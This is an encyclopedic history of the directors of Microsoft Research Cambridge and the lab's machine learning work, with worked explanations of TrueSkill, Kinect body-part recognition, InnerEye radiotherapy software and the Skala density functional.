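# The directors of Microsoft Research Cambridge and the lab's machine learning leadership

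## The founding of the lab and its first two directors, 1997 to 2010

Microsoft Research Cambridge, Microsoft's research laboratory in the United Kingdom, opened in 1997 as the first overseas site of Microsoft Research. The company had founded that division in 1991 for basic and applied research in computer science and based it at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington. Six people have run the Cambridge lab. The early ones had the title of managing director, which later became lab director.

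| Director | Years | Research field |
|---|---|---|
| Roger Needham | 1997–2003 | Computer systems and security |
| Andrew Herbert | 2003–2010 | Distributed systems |
| Andrew Blake | 2010–2015 | Computer vision |
| Christopher Bishop | 2015–2022 | Machine learning |
| Abigail Sellen | from 2022 | Human-computer interaction |
| Aditya Nori | current director | Programming languages and machine learning |

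Herbert moved up in 2010 to chair Microsoft Research for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, although Microsoft has described him as leading the lab until he retired in 2011.

The fields in the table differ a good deal. How far each director's own subject set the lab's direction depends partly on what a director controls. A director hires the researchers, organises them and divides money and posts among projects. In Microsoft's *60 seconds with … Cambridge Research Lab Director Chris Bishop*, Bishop said the hardest part of the job was weighing risk, cost, timescale and likely impact and then deciding where to bet.

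Redmond made the bigger decisions: whether to have a lab, where to put it, how much to spend and whom to appoint. The Cambridge lab was part of a larger plan. In May 1997 Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote a confidential memo on expanding the company's research at least threefold. Xconomy's *Expansion of Microsoft Research* later made the memo public. Redmond also had some influence over research subjects. Needham (2000), in *Microsoft Research*, wrote that his lab was free to choose its areas but kept out of graphics and natural language understanding because of colleagues' work at headquarters.

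### The founding and the £50 million

Rick Rashid, a computer scientist from Carnegie Mellon University, ran Microsoft Research from Redmond. In *Roger Needham has passed away*, Rashid (2003) recalled that Myhrvold had wanted a European lab from the beginning, and that in the autumn of 1996 they heard informally that Needham might be willing to direct it. They met him that December at a hotel near San Francisco airport, and by the end of the day the lab was going ahead.

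Microsoft confirmed the plan on 17 June 1997. *Microsoft's pounds 50 million brain* (Arthur, 1997) reported that the company would invest £50 million over five years and employ up to 50 specialists, with a further £10 million for a venture capital fund. *Microsoft To Open Lab In Britain*, an Associated Press report in The Spokesman-Review, put the lab's budget at $80 million, which Rubin (1998) converted to £48.9 million in *Profile*. The Irish Times' *Cambridge man can also talk business* still gave the figure as £50 million seven years later, in agreement with the reports of the time.

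Needham told Salon (*Bill's don*, 1998) that the original budget was "a work of imaginative fiction" and was too low. Microsoft had wanted a round number to signal that there would be enough money. By Rubin's figures, the budget was $16 million a year, which was small next to the $2.6 billion a year Microsoft was spending on research and development.

Needham was 62 and had spent his career on operating systems, networks and the security of both. In the 1960s he had the idea of storing passwords in scrambled form, using a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, as most computers now do. According to the University of Cambridge's *Professor Roger Needham*, he headed the university's Computer Laboratory from 1980 to 1995 and spent five or six weeks of most years in Silicon Valley, where he consulted for the research centres of Xerox and Digital Equipment Corporation. This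 work had shown him how companies run research labs, including how they can run them badly.

According to Arthur's *Microsoft finally gets its man* (1997), Microsoft tried for seven years to recruit Needham, starting with an offer to run its research in the United States. Myhrvold dropped the alternatives, including Boston, when he learned that Needham had no other industrial ties. Needham had his own reasons to accept. Maurice Wilkes, his predecessor at the Computer Laboratory, pointed out in The Independent's *Professor Roger Needham* (2003) that the university's retirement age was approaching. Needham's widow, Karen Spärck Jones, also a computer scientist, wrote in the University of Cambridge Computer Laboratory's *Roger Needham* that he was tired of audits and financial pressure and found more freedom at Microsoft than he had had in a university.

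Microsoft picked Needham for his standing and his experience of running labs. It told him to hire the best people and let them do what they were good at, and it did not set a research programme for him. Myhrvold added that Needham would have failed if every project succeeded.

### Two offices by eight in the morning

When Needham took the job, he was also a Pro-Vice-Chancellor of the university, responsible for research, and he held both posts until 1998. Critics saw a conflict of interest. Needham oversaw the university's research while running a company lab that stood to gain from the partnership between the two. Alec Broers, the Vice-Chancellor, told Times Higher Education in June 1997 that he was putting university land and money into plans for a new computer laboratory alongside Microsoft's investment. Needham also expected his Microsoft researchers to teach at the university and mentor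 its doctoral students.

Needham told *Computing* that he understood some people were concerned, but that the two roles did not conflict. He responded more fully to a broader complaint by Bill O'Neill, an editor at *The Guardian*, that the deal looked likely to shackle Cambridge staff to a ruthless company. In the Salon interview, he said that the lab recruited internationally and was not an outpost for Cambridge University scientists, and that American firms already owned nearly every serious computing lab in Britain. This is a reasonable reply to O'Neill, but it does not address the narrower objection to Needham holding both roles, which lapsed only when his university posts ended.

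However, he conceded in Durham's (1998) *View from the Fens Windows* that he had usually been in both offices by eight in the morning, which left him little chance to work on security, his own subject.

### Machine learning arrives by way of one hire

Needham let recruitment decide the lab's research subjects. He told Durham that the way to ruin was to choose an important area first and then hire someone merely plausible to fill it. Nobody had planned to include programming-language theory, for instance, until Luca Cardelli, a leading Italian theorist, walked past while Needham and his deputy Derek McAuley were having coffee in the Computer Laboratory's kitchen. They hired him, and he attracted others.

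Machine learning, the building of programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules, came to the lab in much the same way. Redmond had started earlier. In *Twenty Years of Machine Learning at Microsoft*, Platt dates the company's work in the field to 1992. Needham was interested in neural networks, which are learning programs made of many simple connected units, and he asked headquarters whether Cambridge should work on them. Headquarters replied that he could if he managed to hire one of two named people, and should otherwise leave the subject to Redmond.

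He recruited one of them, Christopher Bishop of Aston University, who would later direct the lab and then found Microsoft's AI for Science team. Bishop was a theoretical physicist who had moved into fusion research and used neural networks to control hot plasma in real time. Bishop was already in Cambridge, running a six-month programme on neural networks at the Isaac Newton Institute that began on 1 July 1997, the month the lab started work.

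Scientific Computing World's *Teaching computers to think and play games* recounts how Bishop built up a machine learning group. Mike Tipping, who worked on Bayesian statistics, stayed at the lab for eight years. Ralf Herbrich, Thore Graepel and Tom Minka also joined and later wrote the group's best-known program together. Andrew Blake joined the lab in 1999 to found the computer vision group (Microsoft, 2013).

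By January 2000 Needham could list learning, vision and adaptive systems among the lab's current work. Work on operating systems was only starting, and he was still putting together a security group, although he had recruited the security specialist Dieter Gollmann early on. This order is surprising because Needham's own field was systems and security. McAuley told Salon that some areas were certain from the outset because they were his and Needham's. Those areas did not crowd out the others. Machine learning at the lab owed more to Redmond's permission and Bishop's availability than to Needham's own research.

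The lab also outgrew the limit he had wanted of about 50 researchers, the most he thought a lab could hold without layers of management. It had 48 in January 2000, according to Durham's *Oxbridge brains reunion at MSR* (2000), and about 60 by the autumn of 2002.

### Andrew Herbert takes over

Needham died of cancer on 28 February 2003. Two days later Rashid told staff that he had asked Andrew Herbert to become managing director, with Bishop and Cardelli as assistant directors. Microsoft (2003) made the appointment public on 10 April, when the lab had 75 researchers.

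Needham's successor, Herbert, also worked on distributed systems, in which many computers on a network act together as one service. In the 1970s he had built one with Needham and Wilkes at the Computer Laboratory. He later founded two companies in Cambridge, sold them to the American software firm Citrix, and joined Microsoft as an assistant director in 2001. He suspected that Needham had brought him in as a possible successor because their expertise overlapped.

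In 2004 he said in The Irish Times that researchers get poorer results when told what to research, so he preferred to give them problems and make sure they had the resources. He wanted new recruits to work partly in an existing group and partly in something quite different, and he thought the lab needed more people who looked at applications. Microsoft was then being heavily criticized over security, but he said management did not come to Cambridge with demands about it. He also meant to keep the distance from headquarters, eight time zones away, that Needham had enjoyed.

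The subjects Herbert mentioned were mainly programming languages and trust and security. But the clearest machine learning success of his years as director came from Bishop's side of the lab and was used in a games console.

### TrueSkill

Xbox Live, Microsoft's online gaming service, had to match strangers of similar ability. Nobody can observe a player's skill directly, so the service had to estimate it from who finished ahead of whom.

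Chess had long used the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised in 1959. Each player's rating is a single number. The winner of a game takes points from the loser, more for an upset than for an expected win, and a constant scales the number of points transferred. A single number does not show how reliable the rating is, so chess organisers treat it as provisional for about the first 20 games. Elo also has no natural way to handle teams or an eight-player free-for-all.

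*TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, replaced the single number for a player's skill with a probabilistic model, which represents uncertainty as probabilities and updates them as data arrive. It describes each player's skill with a bell curve whose mean μ is the best estimate and whose standard deviation σ measures the uncertainty in that estimate. A new player on Xbox Live starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, so their skill could be almost anywhere between 0 and 50.

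In the model, a player's performance in each game varies randomly around their skill, with a standard deviation β of 25/6, because people have good and bad days. A team's performance is the sum of its members' performances. The higher performance wins, but if two performances are within a small margin of each other, the game is a draw.

After a game, the algorithm works backwards from the result to the skills. By Bayes' rule, the new belief about the skills is proportional to the old belief multiplied by the probability of that result given those skills. The exact answer is no longer a bell curve, so the algorithm replaces it with the bell curve that has the same mean and variance, and uses that for the next game. With several teams, it must pass these approximations back and forth between parts of the model until they stop changing, a technique called expectation propagation that comes from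 Minka's doctoral thesis.

For two players the whole update is short. Let player 1 be the winner and player 2 the loser, with no draws and no drift in skill between games:

- c² = 2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²
- t = (μ₁ − μ₂) / c
- v = φ(t) / Φ(t), and w = v · (v + t)
- new μ₁ = μ₁ + (σ₁² / c) · v
- new μ₂ = μ₂ − (σ₂² / c) · v
- for each player, new σ² = σ² · (1 − (σ² / c²) · w)

Here φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t, and Φ(t) is the area under the curve to the left of t, which is also the chance the model gave player 1 of winning. The less likely the result, the larger v becomes and the further both means move.

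When two new players meet, each has σ² = 69.4, and 2β² is 34.7, so c² = 173.6 and c = 13.2. The means are equal, so t = 0, Φ(t) = 0.5, v = 0.798 and w = 0.637. The winner's mean rises by (69.4 / 13.2) × 0.798, or about 4.2, to 29.2, and the loser's falls to 20.8. Each variance is multiplied by 0.745, so both standard deviations fall from 8.3 to 7.2. Under the model, the winner now has about a 76% chance of winning a rematch. A second win would be less surprising, so it would add only about 1.8 points to the winner's mean.

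If the newcomer beats an established player who also has a mean of 25 but a σ of only 2, the newcomer gains 5.3 points and the established player loses 0.3. Elo with a fixed step would move both by the same amount. This difference is the main reason to track σ.

Xbox Live's leaderboards showed a cautious skill estimate, μ − 3σ, which is 0 for a new player and 7.6 for the winner of that first game. The service matched opponents by their hypothetical chance of a draw, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Two newcomers score 0.45, while a newcomer and the veteran score 0.57. Microsoft explains on its TrueSkill page that this is why the system favors matching a beginner with an opponent of known, average skill.

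Herbrich and colleagues tested TrueSkill against Elo on thousands of games from the trial version of *Halo 2*, a shooting game. They counted how often each system predicted the wrong order of finish. They also had each system predict the results of the 20% of games that the other rated as most evenly matched.

| Game type | Elo error, all games | TrueSkill error, all games | Elo error, TrueSkill's picks | TrueSkill error, Elo's picks |
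|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head to head | 33.2% | 32.4% | 40.6% | 30.8% |
| Free-for-all, 8 players | 32.1% | 30.8% | 38.3% | 35.6% |
| Large teams, 8 v 8 | 39.5% | 38.2% | 44.1% | 29.9% |
| Small teams, 4 v 4 | 34.9% | 35.2% | 42.6% | 37.2% |

Across all games, TrueSkill's gain over Elo was slight, about one percentage point in three modes, and Elo was a little ahead in small teams. The gap was wider in the challenge, where Elo predicted the results of TrueSkill's picks much less accurately than TrueSkill predicted those of Elo's. This suggests that TrueSkill was better at finding even matches, which Xbox Live needed. The evidence is less clear for small teams, because in a second test TrueSkill was worse than Elo at identifying which of their games ended in draws. Herbrich and colleagues suspected that the cause was the rule that adds up team members' performances, since most of those games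 were capture-the-flag.

TrueSkill's other claimed advantage was that its ratings settled faster than Elo's. For two of the top free-for-all players, they settled after about ten games, against a theoretical minimum of about five. Two players is a small sample, and the version of Elo used for comparison had a fixed, fairly cautious step. Graepel and Herbrich (2006), in *Ranking and Matchmaking*, acknowledged that a larger step makes Elo converge faster but leaves it less stable, and that shrinking the step as a player gains experience would help. TrueSkill makes that adjustment automatically for each player.

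TrueSkill used only the order in which teams finished and ignored individual scores, so the best player on a losing team still lost points. Many players disliked this, but Graepel and Herbrich argued that if a rating rewarded captured flags, everyone would rush for the flag and some would shoot the teammate carrying it. Microsoft later included individual scores in TrueSkill 2, which launched with *Gears of War 4*, and reports that the newer system estimates a new player's skill much faster.

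## Andrew Blake and Christopher Bishop as directors, 2010 to 2022

Andrew Blake, who had founded the lab's computer vision group, succeeded Herbert in 2010. Microsoft's *Andrew Blake* gives that year for the start of his directorship, and in *Microsoft Research Cambridge*, a review of 2011, Blake called 2011 his first full year as managing director. The Microsoft page that points to 2011 seems to confuse Herbert's move to the regional chairmanship with his retirement from the company, which Microsoft's *Andrew Herbert* dates to September 2011.

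Blake studied mathematics and electrical engineering at Cambridge and MIT and took a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh. He was an academic for 18 years, finally as a professor at Oxford, before he joined Microsoft. He had been a deputy managing director since 2008, according to DataSig. He was the first director to come from computer vision and machine learning, and his group had just finished its best-known work.

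### How Kinect finds a body

Kinect, a camera for Microsoft's Xbox 360 console, went on sale in November 2010 and let people play games by moving their bodies. Each pixel of its 640 × 480 depth image gives the distance to whatever is in front of the camera, to within a few centimetres. From these images, the console had to locate the player's hands, knees and other joints 30 times a second.

Many earlier systems tracked a body from one frame to the next. They could be fast, but they had difficulty finding the player again after losing track. Shotton, Fitzgibbon and colleagues (2011), in *Real-Time Human Pose Recognition in Parts from Single Depth Images*, analysed each frame separately. Their method assigns each pixel on the player to one of 31 body parts, such as the left hand or the upper right torso, and then estimates the positions of the joints from those labels.

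To label a pixel x, the method compares the depths at two nearby points:

f(x) = d(x + u/d(x)) − d(x + v/d(x))

Here d(x) is the depth at pixel x, and u and v are offsets that set the distance and direction of the two points from x. If v is zero and u points upwards, f is large for a pixel at the top of the head, because the upper point falls on the background, which the method treats as very far away. For a pixel on the stomach, f is close to zero, because the upper point falls on the chest at nearly the same depth.

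Dividing the offsets by d(x) corrects for the player's distance. An offset of 100 becomes 50 pixels when the player stands 2 metres away, and 25 pixels at 4 metres. The player also looks half as big at 4 metres, so the point lands on the same part of the body. Each comparison reads at most three pixels and needs at most five arithmetic operations.

One comparison provides little information, so the method chains up to 20 of them in a decision tree. At each branching point, the tree compares one f with a threshold and sends the pixel left or right. The pixel ends at a leaf, which stores a probability for each of the 31 parts. The method averages the probabilities from three separate trees, which together form a decision forest.

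Training chooses the comparisons. At each branching point the program tries 2,000 random pairs of offsets with 50 thresholds each, and keeps the combination with the largest information gain:

G = H(Q) − Σ (|Qₛ| / |Q|) · H(Qₛ)

Q is the set of training pixels that reach the branching point, Qₛ is the subset sent left or right, and H is entropy, a measure of how mixed the labels are. If half the pixels are labeled hand and half head, H is 1 bit. A split that separates them perfectly gains 1 bit, while one that leaves each side 90% pure gains 0.53 bits. Training three trees on a million images took about a day on a cluster of 1,000 processor cores.

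No set of a million depth images with every pixel labelled existed, so the team made one. They recorded about 500,000 frames of people dancing, kicking, driving and navigating menus, then removed near-duplicates to leave 100,000 poses. Computer graphics software applied these poses to 15 body models and varied the height, weight, clothing, hair and camera position. It produced each depth image along with a matching image of the correct labels. Depth images were much easier to generate than ordinary photographs would have been, because the software didn't have to imitate colours or fabric textures.

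The last step is to find the joints. The method places the labelled pixels in three-dimensional space and finds the point where the pixels for each body part are densest, giving more weight to pixels more likely to belong to that part. This point lies on the surface of the body, so the method moves it inwards by about 4 centimetres on average.

Shotton and colleagues counted a predicted joint as correct if it was within 10 centimetres of its true position. Their score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed joints and false ones. The system scored 0.731 on 5,000 synthetic images and 0.914 on 8,808 real frames of 15 people. The test on real frames was easier because the poses were less varied and only the head, shoulders, elbows and hands were included.

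The advertised speed of 200 frames a second on the Xbox's graphics chip applies to a version with a simpler way of finding the joints, which scored 0.677 on the synthetic images. The version that scored 0.731 ran at about 50 frames a second on an eight-core desktop computer. Even so, the method was at least ten times faster than a leading tracker from the year before, and considerably more accurate on that tracker's test data.

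It had trouble with crossed arms and with poses unlike any in the training set. Most of the tests were also limited to players roughly facing the camera. When players could face any direction, left and right became harder to tell apart and the score fell to 0.655.

Accuracy rose with each tenfold increase in training images, until the gains began to tail off at around 100,000. With only 15,000 images, trees deeper than about 17 levels started to overfit, learning quirks of the training images that did not carry over to new ones. This overfitting did not occur with 900,000 images. A later paper, *Efficient Human Pose Estimation from Single Depth Images*, by Shotton, Girshick and colleagues, kept the synthetic images and added a second method.

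### Blake's lab and his departure

Blake, Fitzgibbon, Shotton, Toby Sharp and Mat Cook won the Royal Academy of Engineering's MacRobert Award for Kinect in 2011. But Kinect went on sale the year Blake became director, so it came from the group he had built under Needham and Herbert and had little to do with how he ran the lab.

The lab's other work in 2011 was mostly outside Blake's field. His list of what it had passed to Microsoft's product teams that year included Kinect components and software for recognising organs in medical scans, but also a new version of the programming language F#, asynchronous programming for C#, a security option for C++ and a touch-sensitive mouse. He admitted that his understanding of the lab had been "rather skewed toward certain quarters" and that he was still getting to know the rest. Research takes years to reach a product, so the list is better evidence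 about the lab he inherited than about his own choices.

Blake left in October 2015 to become the first director of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Andrew Blake*. Varsity's *Professor Andrew Blake to lead Alan Turing Institute* reported that the institute had £42 million from the government, £10 million from the Lloyd's Register Foundation and £5 million from each of its five founding universities. Blake stepped down in March 2018 to concentrate on his research, particularly on autonomous vehicles, and later chaired Samsung's AI research centre in Cambridge.

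### Bishop's route from physics

Christopher Bishop became director in 2015. He had earned a doctorate in quantum field theory at Edinburgh, then moved to fusion research because he wanted to do something more practical. On a 2018 Microsoft Research podcast, he said he changed direction after reading Geoffrey Hinton's work on back-propagation, the procedure that trains a neural network by tracing its errors back through its layers. He persuaded his boss to buy him a workstation, taught himself to program and tried neural networks on data from the fusion experiment. He found that physics had prepared him better for machine learning than traditional computer science would have, because machine learning depends on continuous mathematics and probability, while traditional computing depends on logic.

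Bishop's textbooks reflect which methods were popular in the field when he wrote them. *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition* (1995) was followed by *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006), which centred on probability and became a standard text. He returned to neural networks with *Deep Learning: Foundations and Concepts*, written with his son Hugh. Microsoft's *Christopher Bishop* reports that this was Springer Nature's best-selling book in both 2024 and 2025.

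Bishop told Microsoft that leadership was "facilitating and enabling, rather than directing", which is close to what Needham and Herbert had said. But he did choose one direction for the lab, since he also said that he had made healthcare AI one of its focal points.

This focus probably explains why Hines (2017) mistakenly announced Ian Buchan, a professor of public health informatics at Manchester, as the "new Director" of Microsoft Research in Cambridge in September 2017. Buchan was joining the leadership of Healthcare NExT, a Microsoft health initiative. Microsoft (2017) had named Bishop as lab director that May, and he kept the post until 2022, when he left to found AI for Science.

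### The case for writing assumptions down

Bishop's argument for probabilistic models starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning algorithm does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. An algorithm can do well on a particular problem only if its assumptions suit that problem, so Bishop thought people should choose them deliberately and write them down. He called this model-based machine learning. The model is a mathematical statement of the assumptions, and Bayes' rule combines it with the data.

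His favourite example was Clutter, an Outlook feature that the lab built with Microsoft's Exchange team to separate urgent email from the rest. It used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which starts with what is true of users in general and then adapts to each person.

In a simplified version, suppose the average user reads 20% of newsletters, and the model gives this average as much weight as ten observed emails. If a new user reads all of their first five newsletters, the estimate for that user rises to (2 + 5) / (10 + 5), or 47%. If the average instead counts for as much as 100 emails, the estimate rises only to (20 + 5) / (100 + 5), or 24%. The second model does better if the user is typical and those five emails were a fluke, but its estimate will stay too low for a long time if the user really does read every newsletter. Bishop acknowledged that a machine with strong but mistaken assumptions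 can be very confident about bad predictions.

Each new model normally needs its own algorithm, which someone has to derive. Infer.NET, a software library built at the lab by Tom Minka, John Winn and colleagues, automates that step. The programmer describes the unknown quantities, how uncertain they are initially and how they give rise to the data. Infer.NET then generates the code that updates the probabilities, using methods such as expectation propagation, which TrueSkill also uses. If an assumption is wrong, the programmer can change the description without redoing the mathematics. Microsoft made the library open source in 2018.

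This approach suits problems whose structure people can describe, such as who beat whom in a game. It is much harder to describe what makes a grey patch in a scan part of a kidney.

### Deep learning and InnerEye

Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, gets around this by learning the useful features of an image from examples. Bishop thought that machine learning had progressed fairly steadily, and that deep learning seemed sudden because it made old ideas accurate enough to be useful, first in speech recognition and image analysis. He did not think it refuted the no free lunch theorem, but he accepted that deep networks might suit a very wide range of real problems.

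The change is clearest in the lab's medical imaging work. Its early software for finding organs in scans used decision forests, as Kinect did. By 2020 the project, InnerEye, used convolutional neural networks, which detect small local patterns in an image and combine them into larger ones. The task was still much like Kinect's, since the network had to label every point in a three-dimensional scan.

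InnerEye was used mainly to plan radiotherapy. Before treatment, a doctor outlines the healthy organs near the tumour so that the radiation can avoid them. This can take up to three hours per patient, according to Cambridge University Hospitals' *Artificial intelligence developed by and for the NHS at Addenbrooke's*.

In *Evaluation of Deep Learning to Augment Image-Guided Radiotherapy* (2020), Oktay, Nanavati and colleagues, including Bishop and the later lab director Aditya Nori, tested the software using 519 pelvic and 242 head and neck CT scans from eight clinical sites. Experts had outlined 15 organs and other structures on the scans. The team trained the networks on some of the scans and tested them on others, including scans from sites that had supplied no training data.

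Experts do not draw identical outlines, so the study compared how much the software's outlines differed from the experts' with how much the experts' outlines differed from one another. The software's differences were within the range found among experts for 13 of the 15 structures.

On ten head and neck scans, correcting the software's outlines took about 5 minutes per scan. Drawing them from scratch took an oncologist 73 minutes and another expert reader 87. The study reported a 93% time saving. *Error in Abstract* (2020), a published correction, clarified that both manual times were for head and neck scans, so the 93% does not cover prostate scans.

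Microsoft describes the result as planning "13 times faster". The gain in hospital use has been smaller. The team released its toolkit as open source in September 2020 (HTN, *Microsoft Research Project InnerEye releases its AI software as open source*, 2020). Raj Jena, an oncologist at Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge, used the code and a £500,000 NHS grant to build a clinical tool called OSAIRIS. The University of Cambridge's *OSAIRIS* gives the preparation time as about 35 minutes, down from 90, for around 120 patients a month, which is about 2.5 times faster. The hospital gain is probably smaller because the study timed only the outlining of organs, while preparation includes other work that the software does not speed up.

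In masked tests, doctors could not tell OSAIRIS's outlines from a colleague's. An oncologist still checks every scan. Jena's team needed more than 18 months of work on clinical risk to turn the open-source code into a medical device. Microsoft has since archived InnerEye and no longer maintains it. Anyone can still copy the code, but hospitals that rely on it have to maintain their own versions.

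InnerEye fits Bishop's decision to make healthcare a priority, but this line of work began before he became director. The lab was already passing organ-recognition software to Microsoft's product teams in 2011, under Blake.

### Bishop on AI's benefits and risks

Bishop also advised the British government. He was a founding member of the UK AI Council, a committee of outside experts, and in 2019 he joined the Prime Minister's Council for Science and Technology.

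Bishop made his best-known public statement on AI risk in April 2016, after the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had warned that advanced AI might threaten humanity. Gorey (2016), in *AI expert*, reported that Bishop completely disagreed with them. He thought AI was at least decades away from escaping human control, and that talk of Terminators could lead people to "end up throwing the baby out with the bathwater". According to IFLScience, he considered harmful bias a more likely problem.

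Yet Bishop, Hawking and Musk all signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute in 2015. The letter was mainly a call for research on making AI reliable and beneficial, though Gorey describes it as a call for regulation. Someone could sign it without sharing Hawking's fears, and Bishop did accept that such a powerful technology carried some risks. He disagreed with Hawking and Musk largely about timing and emphasis. Even if the danger was decades away, how early to start preparing for it would still be an open question.

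By 2019 he was arguing more strongly for the benefits. At Future Decoded, a Microsoft event in London, he said that failing to collect and use data "will literally cost lives" and that in many cases it might be unethical not to deploy AI. His example was John Snow, the doctor who mapped cholera cases in 1850s London, traced them to a water pump and had its handle removed. He added that AI had to be "grounded in trust".

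The cholera story is good evidence that data can save lives, but it does not show that fear of AI was keeping useful tools from patients. With OSAIRIS, Jena singled out the 18 months spent on clinical risk, and that work also helps earn the trust Bishop was asking for.

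## Bishop's AI for Science team, since 2022

Bishop stepped down as director of the Cambridge lab in the summer of 2022 to start a team that applies machine learning to the natural sciences. Microsoft first called it AI4Science and later renamed it AI for Science. The team is a unit of Microsoft Research separate from the Cambridge lab, although some of its staff work in Cambridge. At the start it also had people in China and the Netherlands.

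In IEEE Spectrum's *Supercomputer Emulator*, Bishop said he saw a very exciting opportunity over the next decade where machine learning meets physics, chemistry and biology, and that he had been "kind of 25 years early". In *The Revolution in Scientific Discovery* (2024), he called scientific discovery the most important use of AI.

As lab director, Bishop had been responsible for programming languages, security and much else besides machine learning. He left the lab to lead the new team, which worked only on the combination of science and machine learning that he had spent his early career on. His own field shaped the team's direction more fully than any director's field had shaped the Cambridge lab's.

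In *AI4Science to empower the fifth paradigm of scientific discovery*, Bishop pointed to two existing projects that the team built on. Tie-Yan Liu's group in China had built Graphormer, a package for training models of molecules, and used it to win a competition on simulating catalysts. Researchers in Cambridge were working with the drug company Novartis on AI that helps design medicines.

### The fifth paradigm

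Bishop based his case for the team on a history of science by Jim Gray, a Turing Award winner who had worked at Microsoft. Gray divided science into four paradigms, and Bishop proposed a fifth. Gray's four were observation, theory written as equations, numerical solution of those equations by computer, and analysis of very large data sets. Each added to the earlier ones without replacing them.

His argument starts from a remark by the physicist Paul Dirac, who wrote in 1929 that physicists knew the laws behind all of chemistry but that the equations were far too complicated to solve. Computers can solve Schrödinger's equation, which describes molecules and materials, very accurately, but only for a handful of atoms. Anything larger needs approximations, and these still take so much computation that quantum chemistry is one of the largest uses of supercomputers.

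Every solution, however, pairs a question with an answer, such as an arrangement of atoms with its energy, and so can serve as a labelled training example. Researchers can make as many of these as their computing budget allows. A neural network trained on enough of them can estimate the answer for a new arrangement without solving the equation, sometimes several orders of magnitude faster. Bishop calls such a network an emulator. Speed matters because there are around 10⁶⁰ possible small-molecule drugs. The Cambridge lab had already used computer-generated training data for Kinect.

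Emulators save time only if people use them a lot. Suppose a simulation takes an hour, the emulator takes a second, and training needs 100,000 simulations. Getting a million answers then takes about 100,300 hours of computing instead of a million, counting the training simulations but not the training itself. For a thousand answers, running the simulations directly is faster, since it takes only 1,000 hours.

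Bishop's argument is weak where he describes simulated data as "perfectly labelled", because the labels are only as good as the simulation. In *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, a 2025 paper from Bishop's own team, Luise, Huang and colleagues point out that models trained on approximate calculations inherit the errors in those calculations.

A network can also go wrong on cases unlike its training data. When Luise and colleagues trained their model only on molecules at rest and along the paths of reactions, it predicted the shapes of molecules no better than a fairly basic conventional method. They had to add about 20,000 slightly distorted molecules to the training data to fix this. Such errors are a problem for a tool meant to search for new substances, since the most interesting candidates may be the least like its training data. Bishop accepted that emulators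 had a long way to go before they were fast, robust and general enough for everyday use.

### Skala

Skala, the model in that paper, is meant to make the simulations themselves more accurate. It is a part of density functional theory (DFT), the standard way to calculate the properties of molecules and materials.

The computation needed to solve Schrödinger's equation grows exponentially with the number of electrons. DFT avoids this by working with the electron density, which gives the concentration of electrons at each point in space. A functional is a rule that turns a whole function, such as the density, into a single number, such as an energy. DFT is exact in principle, but nobody knows the exact form of the exchange–correlation functional, which accounts for quantum effects in how electrons interact. Chemists have looked for a good general one for more than 60 years and have hundreds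 of approximations to choose from.

Better approximations usually take more computing time. Semi-local functionals use only the density and a few related quantities at each point, and their computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. Hybrid functionals add a term that depends on the electrons' wavefunctions across the molecule, so their computing time grows with the fourth power. If the molecule doubles in size, a semi-local calculation takes 8 times as long and a hybrid one takes 16 times as long.

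The usual target is an error below about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), which chemists call chemical accuracy. At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in a reaction's energy barrier changes the reaction's predicted speed about fivefold.

Skala calculates the exchange–correlation energy as

E = −C ∫ (ρ↑^(4/3) + ρ↓^(4/3)) · f dr

Here ρ↑ and ρ↓ are the densities of spin-up and spin-down electrons, C is a constant of about 0.93, and the integral runs over all space. If f were 1 everywhere, this would be the exchange energy in the simplest approximation, which treats the electrons around each point as a uniform gas. The neural network supplies a better f at each point.

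At each point on a grid of roughly 10,000 to a million points, the network receives the density, how steeply the density changes, and the local kinetic energy of the electrons. It also passes information between the grid points and a coarser set of points around each atom, so f at one point can depend on the density elsewhere. The network has only 385,217 parameters, of which about 54,000 handle this exchange. Adding those 54,000 parameters cut the average error on a test set by about half.

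The team generated most of the training data by running slow but very accurate wavefunction calculations for hundreds of thousands of cases. About 120,000 of them give atomization energies, the energy needed to separate a molecule into single atoms. Others cover reactions, ionization and weak attractions between molecules. The team added public data and removed any molecule of more than two atoms that matched one in its two main tests. This left about 400,000 energy differences for the current version, Skala 1.1, compared with roughly 150,000 for Skala 1.0.

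A DFT program repeatedly adjusts the density until it finds the lowest energy, and it uses the functional at every step. Running this loop for every training example would have taken too much computation, and the loop would often have failed with an untrained network. The team therefore trained Skala in two stages. The first used fixed densities from B3LYP, an older functional, paired with the accurate energies. The second, which was shorter, used densities that Skala itself produced. Both the energies and the densities improved in the second stage, which suggests that errors in one were not offsetting errors in the other.

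The main test was GMTKN55, a collection of 55 sets of chemical problems. Its overall score is a weighted average error. The table gives this score and the errors on three of the sets, all in kcal/mol.

| Functional | Type | GMTKN55 overall | Atomization energies | Reaction barriers | C₆₀ isomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| revPBE | Semi-local | 8.35 | 7.56 | 7.84 | 9.85 |
| r²SCAN | Semi-local | 7.25 | 3.88 | 7.01 | 5.32 |
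| B97M-V | Semi-local | 5.56 | 2.87 | 4.15 | 4.85 |
| Skala 1.1 | Learned | 2.80 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 8.16 |
| B3LYP | Hybrid | 6.38 | 3.21 | 5.10 | 2.40 |
| M06-2X | Hybrid | 4.83 | 3.02 | 1.22 | 7.86 |
| ωB97X-V | Hybrid | 3.96 | 2.82 | 1.69 | 13.70 |
| ωB97M-V | Hybrid | 3.23 | 2.08 | 1.33 | 11.85 |

Skala had the lowest error on 32 of the 55 sets. Its lead over the best hybrid, ωB97M-V, is modest, but its error is half that of B97M-V, the best conventional semi-local functional in the table. On a graphics chip, Skala's running time was within 30% of r²SCAN's, while hybrids took about three to six times as long as Skala. Those timings exclude the parts of a DFT calculation that are the same for every functional, so Skala's speed advantage over hybrids is smaller for a whole calculation.

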